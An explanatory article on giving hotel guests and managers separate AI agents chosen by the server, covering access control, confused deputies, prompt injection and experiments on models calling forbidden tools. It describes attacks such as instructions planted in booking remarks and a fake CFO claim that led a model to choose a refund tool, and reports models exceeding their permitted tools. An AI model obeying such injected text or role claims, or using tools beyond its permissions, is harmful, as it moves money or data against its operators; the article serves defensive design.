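# Giving guests and administrators separate AI agents, chosen by the server

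## Agents, tools, roles and the attacks that matter here

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, carrying out the actions the model writes until the model gives a final answer. The agent acts through tools, which are ordinary software functions that look up a record, send a message or move money. Many companies offer a single assistant to both customers and employees on their website, and then have to keep the customers away from the employees' tools. One way to do this is to build a separate agent for each group and let the server choose between them. Server code called a router reads the user's role from the server's own records and connects guests to an agent without the dangerous tools. The protection this design gives depends on six conditions.

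Suppose a hotel's website has an assistant that guests use to ask about breakfast hours, look up their bookings and request a late checkout. Managers log in and use the same chat window, where the assistant can also issue refunds and create accounts for new employees. The developer built one agent with all of these tools and added an instruction to its prompt to issue refunds only when a manager asks. A guest who wants her money back can type anything she likes to try to get the model to request a refund. Whether she gets it then depends on what checks, if any, the hotel's software runs on the model's request before sending the money.

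### One tool call from start to finish

A legitimate refund begins when a manager tells the assistant that the hotel charged booking 5512 twice for parking and asks it to return 40 euros. The hotel's program sends the model a request containing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool list and the conversation so far. Together these form the context, which is all the text the model has to work from. Each entry in the tool list gives a tool's name, purpose and arguments; the refund tool takes a booking number and an amount. *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for developers, explains that these descriptions go into the system message in a syntax the model learned in training, so the model receives the tool list as text, like the rest of the context.

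The model returns structured output containing the name of the refund tool, with 5512 and 40 as its arguments. No money has moved yet. The dispatcher, the part of the hotel's program that receives such calls, reads the name, finds the matching function and either runs it or refuses. If the function runs, it contacts the payment system and returns a result. The program adds that result to the context and sends the context back to the model, which writes another tool call or a reply to the manager.

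Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop for the Claude models and says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives a tool's description and the result of a call, but never the code that produces the result. A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers instead of the customer's, but even then the model only requests the call and code carries it out. For those tools, the hotel's main decision is whether to enable them.

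The hotel can therefore restrict tool use at two points. It can choose the tool list before the model writes anything, and it can check calls afterwards in the dispatcher. If the refund tool is left off the list, the model does not receive its description and has much less reason to call it. The model could still call it, because a model can write any string of characters, including a tool name that a user has just typed. Sample code in OpenAI's guide raises an error when a call names an unknown function. This is good practice, but it would not block the refund call in a hotel that keeps the functions for guests and managers in a single program, because the refund function is defined there. The dispatcher has to check the name against the tools allowed for this user's role.

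OpenAI's guide advises developers not to make the model fill in tool arguments that the program already knows. If the user has already picked an order, for example, the refund tool should take no order number, and code should supply it. The guide recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security, because nobody can change a value by steering the model if that value never passes through it.

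The tools can run in a separate program from the chat. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a common way to discover and call tools on other servers. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as an open standard for connecting AI systems to data sources. A hotel that uses MCP might keep the refund function on a payments server, which lists its own tools and runs the calls it receives.

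### Who is asking, and what they may do

A version of the hotel's problem existed in computer security long before language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes an airline where a reservation agent may make bookings and cancel them for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for his flights. The airline might want to withhold the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management.

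Authentication verifies the identity of the person making a request, usually with a password. Authorization determines what that person may do. An assistant that treats a successful login as permission skips the authorization check. A hotel, for example, can be certain who a guest is and still refuse her a refund.

Role-based access control lets an organisation manage authorization without setting permissions for each person. It attaches permissions to roles, such as guest, receptionist or manager, and gives each person a role. When a receptionist becomes a manager, the hotel changes one entry and she gets all the manager's permissions. But a role alone doesn't distinguish between people who share it. The hotel can easily give the guest role permission to look up a booking, but it wants each guest to look up only her own, and the role doesn't include which booking is hers.

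The server also has to keep track of who is connected, because a browser sends each message as a separate request. After a login, the server creates a session, which is its own record of the user and their role, and sends the browser a long random identifier. The browser includes this identifier in every request, and the server uses it to look up the session. The role stays on the server, where the user cannot edit it. Someone who never logs in can also have a session, with the role of guest.

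MCP formerly used the word "session" for a connection between a client and a tool server, which the project removed in July 2026, according to its release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The change does not affect the hotel's login records. The announcement also recommends that servers that need to carry information from one call to the next issue a handle, a kind of reference number, and have the model pass it back as an argument. This seems fine for a half-finished booking, but it would be a poor way to carry a user's role, because the conversation can influence anything the model passes along.

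### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles for protection mechanisms, three of which apply directly to the hotel. One of the three, least privilege, means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. A program that answers questions about breakfast doesn't need a refund function, and without one it can't issue a refund by mistake.

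Under complete mediation, "every access to every object must be checked for authority," so a single check at login is not enough. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the person's authority may have changed in the meantime. In a chat system, if the program fixes a manager's tool list when she opens a conversation at nine and she loses her job at noon, she can still issue refunds at one.

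The remaining principle, fail-safe defaults, has the system start from no access and then list what it permits. This makes mistakes easier to find, because users quickly complain when a developer forgets to permit something they need, while a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed in normal use. An agent that has every tool and a list of prohibitions violates this principle, and a gap in the list leaves it with access it shouldn't have even if the language model follows every prohibition it is given.

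*The Confused Deputy*, a short memoir by Hardy from 1988, shows what can go wrong when a program has more authority than the person using it. It recounts events at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Any customer could use Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler recorded statistics about its use in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer who had learned the name of the billing file chose it as the destination. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the bills.

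The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used its own permission to carry out his request. According to Hardy, the compiler drew authority from both the company and the customer, and had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. Such programs have since been called confused deputies. Hardy also observed that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when the company gave the compiler the additional permission.

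The hotel's single agent is in much the same position. It reaches the payment system with the hotel's credentials, no matter who is typing. It was harmless while it only answered questions about breakfast, but it becomes a deputy once someone adds the refund tool. Tymshare first tried a system call that let the compiler choose which authority to act under, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and also carry the right to use it, so that a customer could only hand over a file he was entitled to write. Separate agents are a blunter solution, in which the guest agent has no authority over refunds for anyone to misuse. A smaller version of the problem remains, because an agent that can open every guest's booking still has more authority than any one guest.

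### Prompt injection, and why a prompt is not an access control

Hardy's customer needed to know a file name, but the user of an agent can attack it in plain language. This is called prompt injection, the use of text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the chat. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves it somewhere the model will later read through a tool call, such as a web page, an email or the remarks field of a hotel booking.

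Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, trace the attack to the lack of separation between instructions and data. An ordinary processor can mark a region of memory as data and block the execution of anything in it. A language model has no equivalent, because it computes its next output from the whole context, and every part of the context can influence the result. Kim and colleagues add that the attacker's text need not look like an order. If a user asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, a false guide containing a harmful command is enough.

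Models can't simply ignore all instructions in the text they read, because they often need them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tool's documentation changes an agent's behaviour by design, since the agent learns from it how to use the tool. Similarly, an agent summarising one bug report may notice that it depends on another and summarise both, changing its task because of something it read. Such changes differ from an attack in where the text came from and how far the task shifts, but agents have no reliable way to tell where text came from.

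The developer's instruction that only managers may have refunds is text in the same context as the guest's messages, and it competes with them. The model also cannot verify who the guest is unless code supplies that information. Kim and colleagues write that rules in a system prompt, and training a model on security rules, shape its behaviour only probabilistically, so attackers can get around them. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a gatekeeper that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized requests, which leaves 1% for an attacker to use. That figure is hypothetical, and experiments have since measured real failure rates, but even a low rate matters when a guest can keep trying. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 1%, a guest who tried 100 times would have a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not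 independent, because a model may refuse the same request every time, and a persistent guest will change her wording and keep whatever seems to work.

A dispatcher that compares a tool name with a list gives the same answer every time. It can have bugs, and Saltzer and Schroeder conceded that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, but a programmer can read it, test it and repair it. No comparable inspection can establish that a model will always refuse. Christodorescu and colleagues still see value in making models more resistant to attack, as one layer among several, with deterministic checks such as access control around them. A line in the prompt about refunds may well prevent some honest misunderstandings, but it gives no assurance of stopping someone who is trying to get past it, which an access control has to do.

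### The attackers

An anonymous visitor has no account and little to lose. She can open as many conversations as she likes and write whatever she likes in them. With modest technical skill, she can also bypass the chat window and send requests directly to the server, so restrictions that exist only in the web page, such as a hidden button, won't stop her.

An attacker logged in as an ordinary user is harder to tell from the people the hotel wants to serve. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication in a shared system was that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. He has a real password and a real session, and the guest agent is supposed to open his booking for him. He may try to use a manager's tools, or he may use his own tools to ask for another guest's booking. If he can get the assistant to create a manager's account, he can log in as a manager and no longer needs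 prompt injection.

An outsider can attack an agent without opening the chat, by writing a review or sending an email and waiting for someone at the hotel to ask an agent about it. Kim and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, whose victim is the agent's user, and note that agents by default had full access to all of their tools at any time. The attacker's own permissions hardly matter. If a manager's agent reads the review, a role check will pass because the session is genuine and the manager's role permits refunds. Hotel guests can attack in the same way, by writing in the remarks field of a booking that a manager's agent will open later.

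Having the server choose the agent does not stop a dishonest manager or a thief with a manager's password, because the server connects anyone logged in as a manager to the manager's tools.

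## How the server picks the agent, step by step

The hotel can split its single agent in two. Guests get three tools: `search_rooms` finds free rooms for given dates, `show_my_booking` displays a booking, and `request_cancellation` queues a request for a front-desk employee to decide on. Managers get the same three and four more. `refund` sends money back to a guest's card, `change_rate` sets the price of a room, `create_user` opens an account for a new employee, and `grant_role` changes what an existing account may do. `create_user` and `grant_role` are probably the most dangerous of the seven, even though they move no money, because either could turn a guest into a manager.

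Some of the protection comes from limiting what the guest tools can do. Guests' cancellation requests go into a queue for an employee to review instead of taking effect immediately. If the model mistakes a question about cancellation terms for a cancellation request, it wastes a minute of the employee's time, but the guest keeps the room.

### One message from arrival to reply

The server runs the same code for every message, whoever sent it:

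```
AGENTS = {
  "guest":   { prompt: GUEST_PROMPT,
               tools: [search_rooms, show_my_booking, request_cancellation],
               credentials: GUEST_ACCOUNT },
  "manager": { prompt: MANAGER_PROMPT,
               tools: [search_rooms, show_my_booking, request_cancellation,
                       refund, change_rate, create_user, grant_role],
               credentials: MANAGER_ACCOUNT }
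}

handle(message):
  session = find_session(message.cookie)
  role    = current_role(session)
  agent   = AGENTS.get(role, AGENTS["guest"])     # unknown role: guest agent
  context = agent.prompt + agent.tools
            + load_memory(session, agent) + message.text

  repeat up to 20 times:
    output = model(context)
    if output is a reply:
      save_memory(session, agent, message, output)
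      return output
    if current_role(session) != role:
      return "Your access has changed. Please start again."
    if output.tool not in agent.tools:
      result = "refused"
    else:
      result = run(output.tool, output.arguments,
                   session.user, agent.credentials)
    context = context + output + result

  return "Sorry, this took too many steps."
```

`find_session` looks up the session. `current_role` then looks up the user's role in the staff database and returns "guest" for anyone who has not logged in. The router then picks one of the two agents from a fixed table. Both agents can use the same language model because they differ only in their prompt, tools, credentials and memory.

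If the role is missing from the table, the server gives the user the guest agent, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. Suppose the hotel adds a night auditor role to its staff database but not to the table. The night auditor can then only search for rooms until a developer adds the role to the table. Defaulting to the administrator agent would have let her issue refunds and call `grant_role`.

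Before any tool runs, the dispatcher checks its name against this agent's list. If a tool runs other tools, the dispatcher must check their names too. Avo makes software for building administration panels, and its *Agents and tools* describes an assistant with an `execute_tool` function that calls tools on outside MCP servers by name. The user must click to approve each call unless she has chosen to always allow that tool. If the hotel's guest agent had a tool like this, a list that named only `execute_tool` would restrict very little.

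The function gets the user from the session, and the model supplies only the other arguments. Avo's server code likewise sets the acting user and the current conversation on each tool, and the model has no argument that can change them.

### What must never set the role

The server can't trust a role sent by the browser, because a user can change it. If the guest and manager chat pages each send their role in a field, a guest can edit that field and be treated as a manager. Tests that use the pages as intended won't catch this. A header, one of the labelled lines a browser sends with a request, is no safer when it comes from the client. Some companies have a gateway that checks the login and adds a header with the user's name for the servers behind it. This can be safe, but only if the gateway deletes any such header that arrives from outside and the servers accept requests only from the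 gateway.

The server can detect changes to a signed token, even though the client carries it. The login service writes the user's roles into the token and adds a cryptographic signature, which the server verifies on arrival. Changing "guest" to "manager" makes the signature invalid. Frontegg, which sells login and access software, takes roles from such tokens, as its *Access control* explains.

Nothing a user types into the chat should set the role either, not even a correct password. If the hotel wants managers to log in through the chat, ordinary code has to check the password and record the result in the session. A prompt that tells the model to accept a certain PIN leaves the decision to the model, and a guest may be able to get the model to reveal the PIN.

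The model's output is the least obvious of the four because it comes from the hotel's own program. A tool with an argument called `role` or `user_id` lets the model choose whose authority it uses. *VIVID* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system at a Chinese state-owned tourism company with more than 1,500 operational staff that avoids this. Before a tool runs, a gateway checks the user's role and adds the authorization data itself, and neither the user nor the model can reach that data. This matters even without an attacker, because the model makes mistakes. In a test on 283 queries, it completed every step correctly for 59%. When it had picked the right tool, its arguments matched the reference answer 81% of the time. This was a small model with 8 billion parameters, and larger ones would presumably do better, but a user's rights shouldn't depend on an argument that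 is wrong about one time in five.

### When the role changes during a conversation

Suppose a woman has been chatting as an anonymous guest and then logs in as a manager in the same window. At login the server should issue a new session identifier and cancel the old one, so that anyone who knew the old one does not gain her manager access. Her next message arrives under the new session, and the router sends it to the administrator agent, which has all seven tools.

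The administrator agent starts with an empty history because the server cannot know who typed the earlier messages. If the window is open on a tablet in the lobby, an earlier visitor may have left text there that could lead the administrator agent to issue a refund. The code therefore stores memory by session and agent together. The page can still show the administrator the old messages, since they cannot influence the model until a program puts them in its context, and she can copy a booking number from them if she needs one. Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet* also recommends isolating memory between users and between sessions. It reproduces a text from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks.

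A manager may also lose her job while her chat is still open. Once someone removes her role from the staff database, the server sends her next message to the guest agent, which has three tools. The guest agent should not load her earlier history, which may contain other guests' names and details. She has already read those details, but the guest agent does not need data that it could not have looked up itself, and someone else may use her browser later.

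An agent may also be in the middle of a job at noon. Suppose she asked it at 11:59 to refund twenty guests for a cancelled concert. The calls might take several minutes, so the code rereads her role before each one and stops if it has changed. This doesn't reverse refunds already sent or remove accounts she opened with `create_user`, and the hotel has to look for those accounts separately.

Role changes are a recognised security risk. OWASP (2025) includes identity and privilege abuse in its top ten risks for agentic applications. According to Auth0's *How to fix five critical AI agent security risks*, this category covers credentials cached across sessions and gaps between checking a permission and using it. Avo rebuilds its assistant's tools for every message and authorizes each call when the model makes it. Signed tokens handle role changes less well. If a manager gets a token at nine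 o'clock and then loses the role, the server still treats them as a manager at one, unless the token has expired or the server also checks its own records. Tokens that expire after a few minutes reduce the problem but need renewing more often.

### The guarantee

Under this design, a guest session can do only what the guest tools can do with the guest credentials, whatever the model writes.

Everything the model writes is either a reply, which the server sends to the guest's browser, or a tool call. The dispatcher refuses calls to tools outside the guest list, and runs calls to the three guest tools under the guest account with whatever arguments the model chose. The only actions a guest session can cause are therefore calls to these three functions, with any arguments and in any order. This limit doesn't depend on the model behaving well, and would hold even if the guest had written the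 model's output herself. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) call this approach architectural containment, and contrast it with behavioural containment, which relies on prompts that tell the model to behave safely.

Credentials are a second limit on each agent, behind the tool list. Suppose `search_rooms`, which is meant to look up free rooms, has a bug that lets a strangely worded argument alter the database query. If the guest agent's database account can only read room availability, the altered query can't do anything more, but if both agents share a powerful account, it might reach room rates and employee accounts. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* advises app developers to have a model act with its user's specific permissions, not with a broader account that belongs to the app. Auth0 gives the example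 of an agent whose only tool is for the calendar, but that tool logs in with a token for the user's entire Google account.

The guarantee still allows a lot of bad behaviour. The guest agent can tell a guest that her refund is on its way when it cannot send one. It can file 500 cancellation requests in an hour unless the hotel limits the rate. If `show_my_booking` accepts any booking number, the agent can give a guest the details of a stranger's stay.

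### Six conditions

The hotel's code works as promised only under certain conditions, several of which involve parts of the system not shown above.

1. Code outside the model enforces the tool list, both when the program offers tools and when the model calls one. Leaving a tool off the list is not enough, because models sometimes call tools they were never offered.
2. Every route to the tools applies the role. The hotel may also have a phone app, a WhatsApp number, an MCP server and a script that runs at night. A refund function that checks nobody's role on one of these routes is open to anyone who finds that route.
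3. The role comes from a proven identity. A router that reads the role correctly from a session is no use if the login behind it accepts anyone who knows a manager's email address.
4. Permitted tools check their arguments against the user's rights. `show_my_booking` must refuse a booking that belongs to someone else.
5. Text written by guests cannot steer the administrator agent. Guests write booking remarks, reviews and reasons for cancelling, and managers will ask their agent to read them.
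6. The agents share no credentials or runtime through which one can reach the other. If both run in one process and a guest tool can execute code, that code may be able to read the manager account's password from memory. A tool that lets the guest agent pass requests to the administrator agent causes the same problem without any bug.

Conditions 1, 2, 3 and 6 make the guarantee true. Condition 4 makes it useful, since a guest tool that opens every booking would satisfy the guarantee but expose other guests' private information. Condition 5 deals with indirect prompt injection, in which a guest gets a manager's session to act for her. For example, she could put instructions in the reason field of a cancellation request, which is a permitted use of a guest tool.

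*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the first and fourth conditions. It describes a system of more than 20 agents that operate a large cloud network. Each agent's declaration lists its tools and keeps all others out of the model's context. The agents still regularly tried to call tools outside their list, which Malik and colleagues attribute to hallucinated capabilities. Over eight months the system detected 47 attempts at privilege escalation and blocked them all. Malik and colleagues all work at Microsoft, so these are the company's own figures, and they cannot include attempts that the system failed to detect. Still, they show that a dispatcher has to refuse some calls even when nobody is attacking.

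Most of the refusals in that system were over the arguments passed to a tool rather than the choice of tool. Malik and colleagues conclude that limiting which functions an agent can call is not enough by itself, because an agent allowed to query any device could list the entire network. Similarly, the hotel's guest agent could go through booking numbers one by one.

### A setting that restricts builders and not users

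Glean sells workplace software that employees use to search their company's data and build agents. Its role-based access to tools lets administrators decide which people or departments may add a tool to an agent or configure it there, according to Glean's *Managing tool access*. People outside those groups can still run the tool inside an agent that someone else has built and shared.

Suppose the hotel uses software of this kind and lets only managers add `refund` to an agent. A manager builds a complaints agent with the refund tool and shares it with the front desk. A receptionist cannot add `refund` to her own agent, but she can ask the complaints agent for a refund. Whether the refund goes through depends on which account the tool uses. Glean describes running a shared agent as "permission-aware" and subject to the tool's credentials and the permissions of the connected application. If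 the tool connects to the payment system with the receptionist's own account, the payment system can reject the refund. But a custom tool can also have embedded credentials, and if those belong to a manager, the payment system cannot distinguish her request from the manager's. The shared agent is then a confused deputy, even though every employee has used the software as intended.

Glean documents all of this, and its instructions have administrators run a shared agent to confirm that other users can still execute the tool. Glean recommends the feature for ensuring that only approved builders can build with tools that carry credentials, and it does that. But an administrator who hears "role-based access to tools" may assume that it controls who can use them. The same setting also affects which tools are available through Glean's MCP servers, so its effect varies by route. To find out whether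 condition 2 holds, the hotel would have to log in as a receptionist and try the refund through each route.

### Three other designs

The hotel could keep a single agent and still control its tools, or keep two agents and choose between them in another way.

| Design | What the model receives in a guest's chat | A new tool that nobody has classified |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents, chosen by the server | Guest prompt and three tools | Neither agent has it |
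| One agent, tool list filtered by role | Common prompt and three tools | Depends on the default |
| One agent with all tools, check on each call | Common prompt and seven tools | Open to guests if its author forgot the check |
| Separate agents, chosen by a model | Whatever the chosen agent has | Neither agent has it |

Filtering the tool list by role comes closest to separate agents. Frontegg applies its rules twice. It removes forbidden tools when an agent requests the list, and checks the user's token again when the agent calls a tool. This satisfies condition 1. If the hotel also switched credentials and memory according to the role, it would effectively have separate agents. In practice, using a single agent makes it easy to leave credentials and memory shared. If a shared prompt includes the refund procedure for managers, the guest's model also receives it and may repeat it to the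 guest.

In Frontegg's product, a tool without a rule is available to every logged-in user, and deleting a rule opens its tools to all of them. If the hotel worked this way and a developer added a tool that exports the guest list, every guest with an account could use it until someone wrote a rule to restrict it. A product could avoid this by denying access to tools without a rule, so the weakness is in the default rather than in filtering itself.

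Avo uses one agent with every tool, whatever the user's permissions. Each tool checks those permissions when the model calls it, and many changes to records also wait for the user to click on a confirmation card. Avo argues that text injected through the data therefore cannot do anything that the user could not already do in the ordinary interface. One advantage of this approach is that the tools follow the same rules as the rest of the application, so nobody has to keep a second set in sync, and a change takes effect on the next call. Another is that the checks can cover individual records, which a list of tool names cannot.

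The drawback is that every tool needs a correct check. If one tool lacks it, anyone can use that tool, and the model already has its name, purpose and arguments. Avo's product is an administration panel, whose users are presumably mostly staff. A hotel that opens its chat to anonymous visitors has more reason to want a second barrier. Experiments have also compared models that lack a tool with models told not to use it, and the results help estimate the benefit of a shorter tool list.

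In the remaining design, a model reads the opening message and decides which agent handles it. Companies often sort questions by topic this way, and it works well enough when a mistake only sends a restaurant question to the bookings agent. It fails as an access control because the user's text determines the model's choice, so the role again depends on what the user claims in the chat.

Del Rosario and colleagues propose using a planning model to divide a task into steps and assign each step to an agent with a role, such as one that may only read data. Code then checks the role against a fixed table of permissions and rejects any action the role doesn't allow, even if it is in the plan. This protects against a confused agent later in the plan, but the planner still chooses the role, so a guest who can influence the planner may be able to influence that choice. The hotel can combine the two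 approaches by having the server set an upper limit on permissions based on the session and letting a model choose among the agents within that limit. For example, a model could send each guest message to either a bookings agent or a restaurant agent, and because neither could issue refunds, a wrong choice could not lead to one.

### The case against separate agents

The most immediate objection to using two agents is that they need two prompts and two sets of tests, and someone who changes the breakfast hours in one prompt may forget to change the other. The developer can easily avoid much of this duplication, because the table in the code refers to tools that are written once, and both prompts can include the same file of facts about the hotel. Testing is harder to share, because a new version of the language model may behave differently with three tools than with seven. But the hotel would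 have to test both cases in any design that shows guests and managers different lists of tools.

Users with several roles are harder to handle. A receptionist may also be staying at the hotel as a guest, and an employee may manage one hotel in a chain and work at the front desk of another. If people could hold any combination of ten roles, giving each combination its own agent would require 1,023 agents (2¹⁰ − 1). Frontegg avoids this by allowing a tool if any of the user's roles permits it. This is simple, but it gives users the permissions of all their roles at all times.

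Separate agents can handle the problem if the user works in one role at a time. The session records which of her roles is active, and she switches with a button that ordinary code handles, never by asking the model. Switching is a nuisance, but a manager could read reviews in a role that can't issue refunds, so hostile text in a review could do less harm. Del Rosario and colleagues take this further and give an agent only the tool it needs for its current step. An agent adding up a bill would have a calculator but no way to send email. One agent per role seems manageable for the hotel's two groups, which hardly overlap, but for ten overlapping roles, a filtered tool list with checks on every call is probably better.

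The last objection is that separate agents may be redundant. If every request to the payment system carries the guest's own identity and the payment system refuses refunds to guests, it makes no difference which agent sent it. This is correct, and a hotel that has to choose between separating its agents and fixing the payment system should fix the payment system. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the same priority, recommending that the systems behind the tools check every request and decide what to allow. Separate agents cannot replace these checks, because choosing an agent does nothing about a guest who asks for the wrong booking.

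Many hotels are not in that position, though, because their payment provider treats the hotel as one customer with one key and has no record of the guest. Only the hotel's own code can then refuse a guest's request. Even where the payment system does check, its rules can contain mistakes, and guests can't trigger them through the chat if their agent has no refund tool. Malik and colleagues use both kinds of limit. In their system, an action must fall within the user's rights, the agent's rights and the limits of the current situation, so an agent can never do more than its user is allowed to do. They acknowledge that detailed rules take more effort to write. The system also blocked 0.3% of legitimate operations, and incidents outside working hours are hard to handle because each agent depends on a person with an active session.

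### What AWS and OWASP recommend

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, says in *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* that prompt instructions are insufficient for authorization and that a deterministic check outside the model should come before every tool call, however the agent arrived at it. Its list of common mistakes includes giving an agent every available tool and failing to pass on the user's identity, which leaves every call running with the agent's own permissions.

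The page recommends Amazon's own products for this, but the same logic applies to other products. A gateway checks each call against written rules, which can refer to the user's role, the call's arguments and circumstances such as the time of day. It denies any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. The example rule lets a clinician reschedule appointments only for patients in her own panel, which is condition 4 applied to a hospital. AWS suggests running new rules in a mode that only logs their decisions before enforcing them, and reviewing permissions every quarter. It also recommends that a person approve operations such as payments, outgoing emails and database changes, and that the program enforce this pause instead of the prompt requesting it. At the hotel, a manager who has to approve each refund might notice one she never asked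 for.

AWS asks that each agent have only the tools it needs for its tasks, which a builder could achieve with a filtered tool list rather than separate agents. The cheat sheet on Y-Security's site is closer to the hotel's design. It recommends separate tool sets for different levels of trust, such as those of internal and user-facing agents. It also recommends isolating agents' environments and preventing privilege escalation through chains of agents, both of which belong to condition 6.

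In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of its top ten risks for applications built on language models, ranked by weighing expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency, the risk that a model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires, rose from sixth place to third, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported. The OWASP announcement also introduced the Agent Control Standard, a donated project meant to extend OWASP's guidance to enforcement while an agent is running.

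Builders should still read sample code before copying it. The cheat sheet includes a Python example that is meant to approve low-risk actions automatically and hold the others for a person. It stores the risk levels as words and compares them with a less-than-or-equal sign, but Python compares words alphabetically. "Critical" and "high" both come before "low", so the code as printed automatically approves fund transfers and database deletions and holds only medium-risk actions.

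## Forbidding a tool compared with removing it: two experiments

The first of the six conditions requires code to enforce the tool list. Writing "only managers may have refunds" in the prompt is much less work, and some hotels might reasonably settle for it if models almost always obeyed. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured how often three models disobey.

Uppala, an independent researcher, assembled 507 tool descriptions in MCP format, covering real services such as the payment company Stripe. Each tool belongs to a domain, such as payments, analytics or identity. In each test, the agent had permission to use tools from one domain, but the task called for a tool from another, as when an analytics agent receives a refund request. Each test showed the model all the tools from both domains, between 71 and 182 in total.

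Uppala wrote the 200 tasks by hand, 50 in each of four categories. Direct requests name the forbidden operation. Indirect requests only imply it, for instance by mentioning an audit that found users who shouldn't have access. Role claims assert a rank or an approval to get past the restrictions. Two-step tasks start with a permitted operation and continue with a forbidden one.

Each model did all the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it received every tool and no guidance. In the second, it received the same tools and a system prompt that listed the permitted ones by name and prohibited all others, however the user framed the task. In the third, a proxy (a program between the agent and the tool servers) removed the other domain's tools before the model saw the list. The table shows the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

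| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | List filtered by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The prompt had a large effect on Llama and a small one on Qwen. A developer could not have predicted this from the first column, where Qwen has the lowest rate. With the prompt, Qwen's 95% confidence interval is 30.5% to 43.9%, far above those of the other two models, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

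Without guidance, Haiku chose a forbidden tool for 96% of role claims, the highest figure in the study. In one, a user claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000, and Haiku chose Stripe's refund tool. Uppala blames training that rewards models for completing tasks and following authority. But nobody had told Haiku about any access controls in this condition, so the 96% isn't evidence that claiming a rank gets a model to ignore a prohibition.

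The runs with the prompt are a better test of that. Once the prompt contained a rule, role claims were the most effective kind of attack on only one of the three models, Haiku, although Uppala calls them the most dangerous kind. Haiku complied with 22% of role claims, compared with 12% of direct requests. Llama complied with 4% of role claims and 6% of direct requests, and Qwen with 34% of role claims and 58% of indirect requests.

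### Problems with the headline figures

Uppala writes in the abstract that models chose unauthorized tools in 48–68% of scenarios "even when explicitly instructed not to". In the results tables, those figures are for the condition without guidance, and the range under explicit instructions is 4–37%. The higher range is evidence about hotels that make the mistake of giving their agent all seven tools and forgetting to write the rule about managers, but not about hotels that wrote the rule.

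The main runs also forced the model to call a tool, whereas most assistants can answer in text. When asked for a forbidden refund, the model could not decline in words, so it could obey the prompt only by calling a permitted tool that didn't fit the request.

Uppala ran another test without this constraint, using 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy. With the rule in the prompt, Haiku called no tool in 99% of them, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. Haiku's result suggests that forcing it to call a tool contributed a lot to its 11.5% rate. Uppala does not say how many of the remaining calls were to forbidden tools, so these numbers can't replace the headline rates.

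Haiku may not have been obeying the rule, either. With the rule in the prompt, it completed only 19.3% of 140 legitimate requests exactly as intended, compared with 77.9% for Llama and 60.7% for Qwen. If Haiku seldom called any tool in this test, its 99% is weak evidence that it followed the rule.

Removing the forbidden tools made the other two models more likely to call no tool on the impossible requests. The share of these requests with no tool call rose from 13% to 29% for Llama and from 35% to 86% for Qwen. Llama still called some permitted tool on the other 71%. At the hotel, an agent that did this might file a cancellation request when a guest asks for a refund.

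With filtering, Llama's success rate on legitimate work rose to 82.1%, Qwen's fell to 48.6% and Haiku's barely changed. Uppala attributes the changes to the different set of tools shown to the model, and reports that the proxy did not block any permitted calls.

The 0% in the last column holds by construction, as Uppala says. The models couldn't select the forbidden tools because the proxy had removed them, so reading the proxy's code would have established the figure without the 600 runs.

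A second check in the proxy is more relevant to condition 1. When a call arrives, the proxy compares the tool with the agent's role again before passing the call on. Uppala doesn't report how many calls this check refused, so the experiment doesn't show whether it refused any. It probably would refuse some in practice, since the agents in Microsoft's cloud network regularly called tools outside their lists.

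Filtering the tool list adds little delay. The proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to produce a list, and 4.4 milliseconds or less in 99% of requests, while a model typically needs between half a second and 30 seconds to respond. Uppala measured the proxy's times on a single machine, and a real network would add some delay. The written rule adds text that the model has to read with every request. Uppala estimates that an allowlist for a registry of 500 tools would take about 25,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

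These corrections narrow the result. Despite an explicit, carefully worded prohibition, all three models chose forbidden tools at least some of the time when they were under pressure and had to choose something. How often they did so depended heavily on the model.

### Do stronger models obey?

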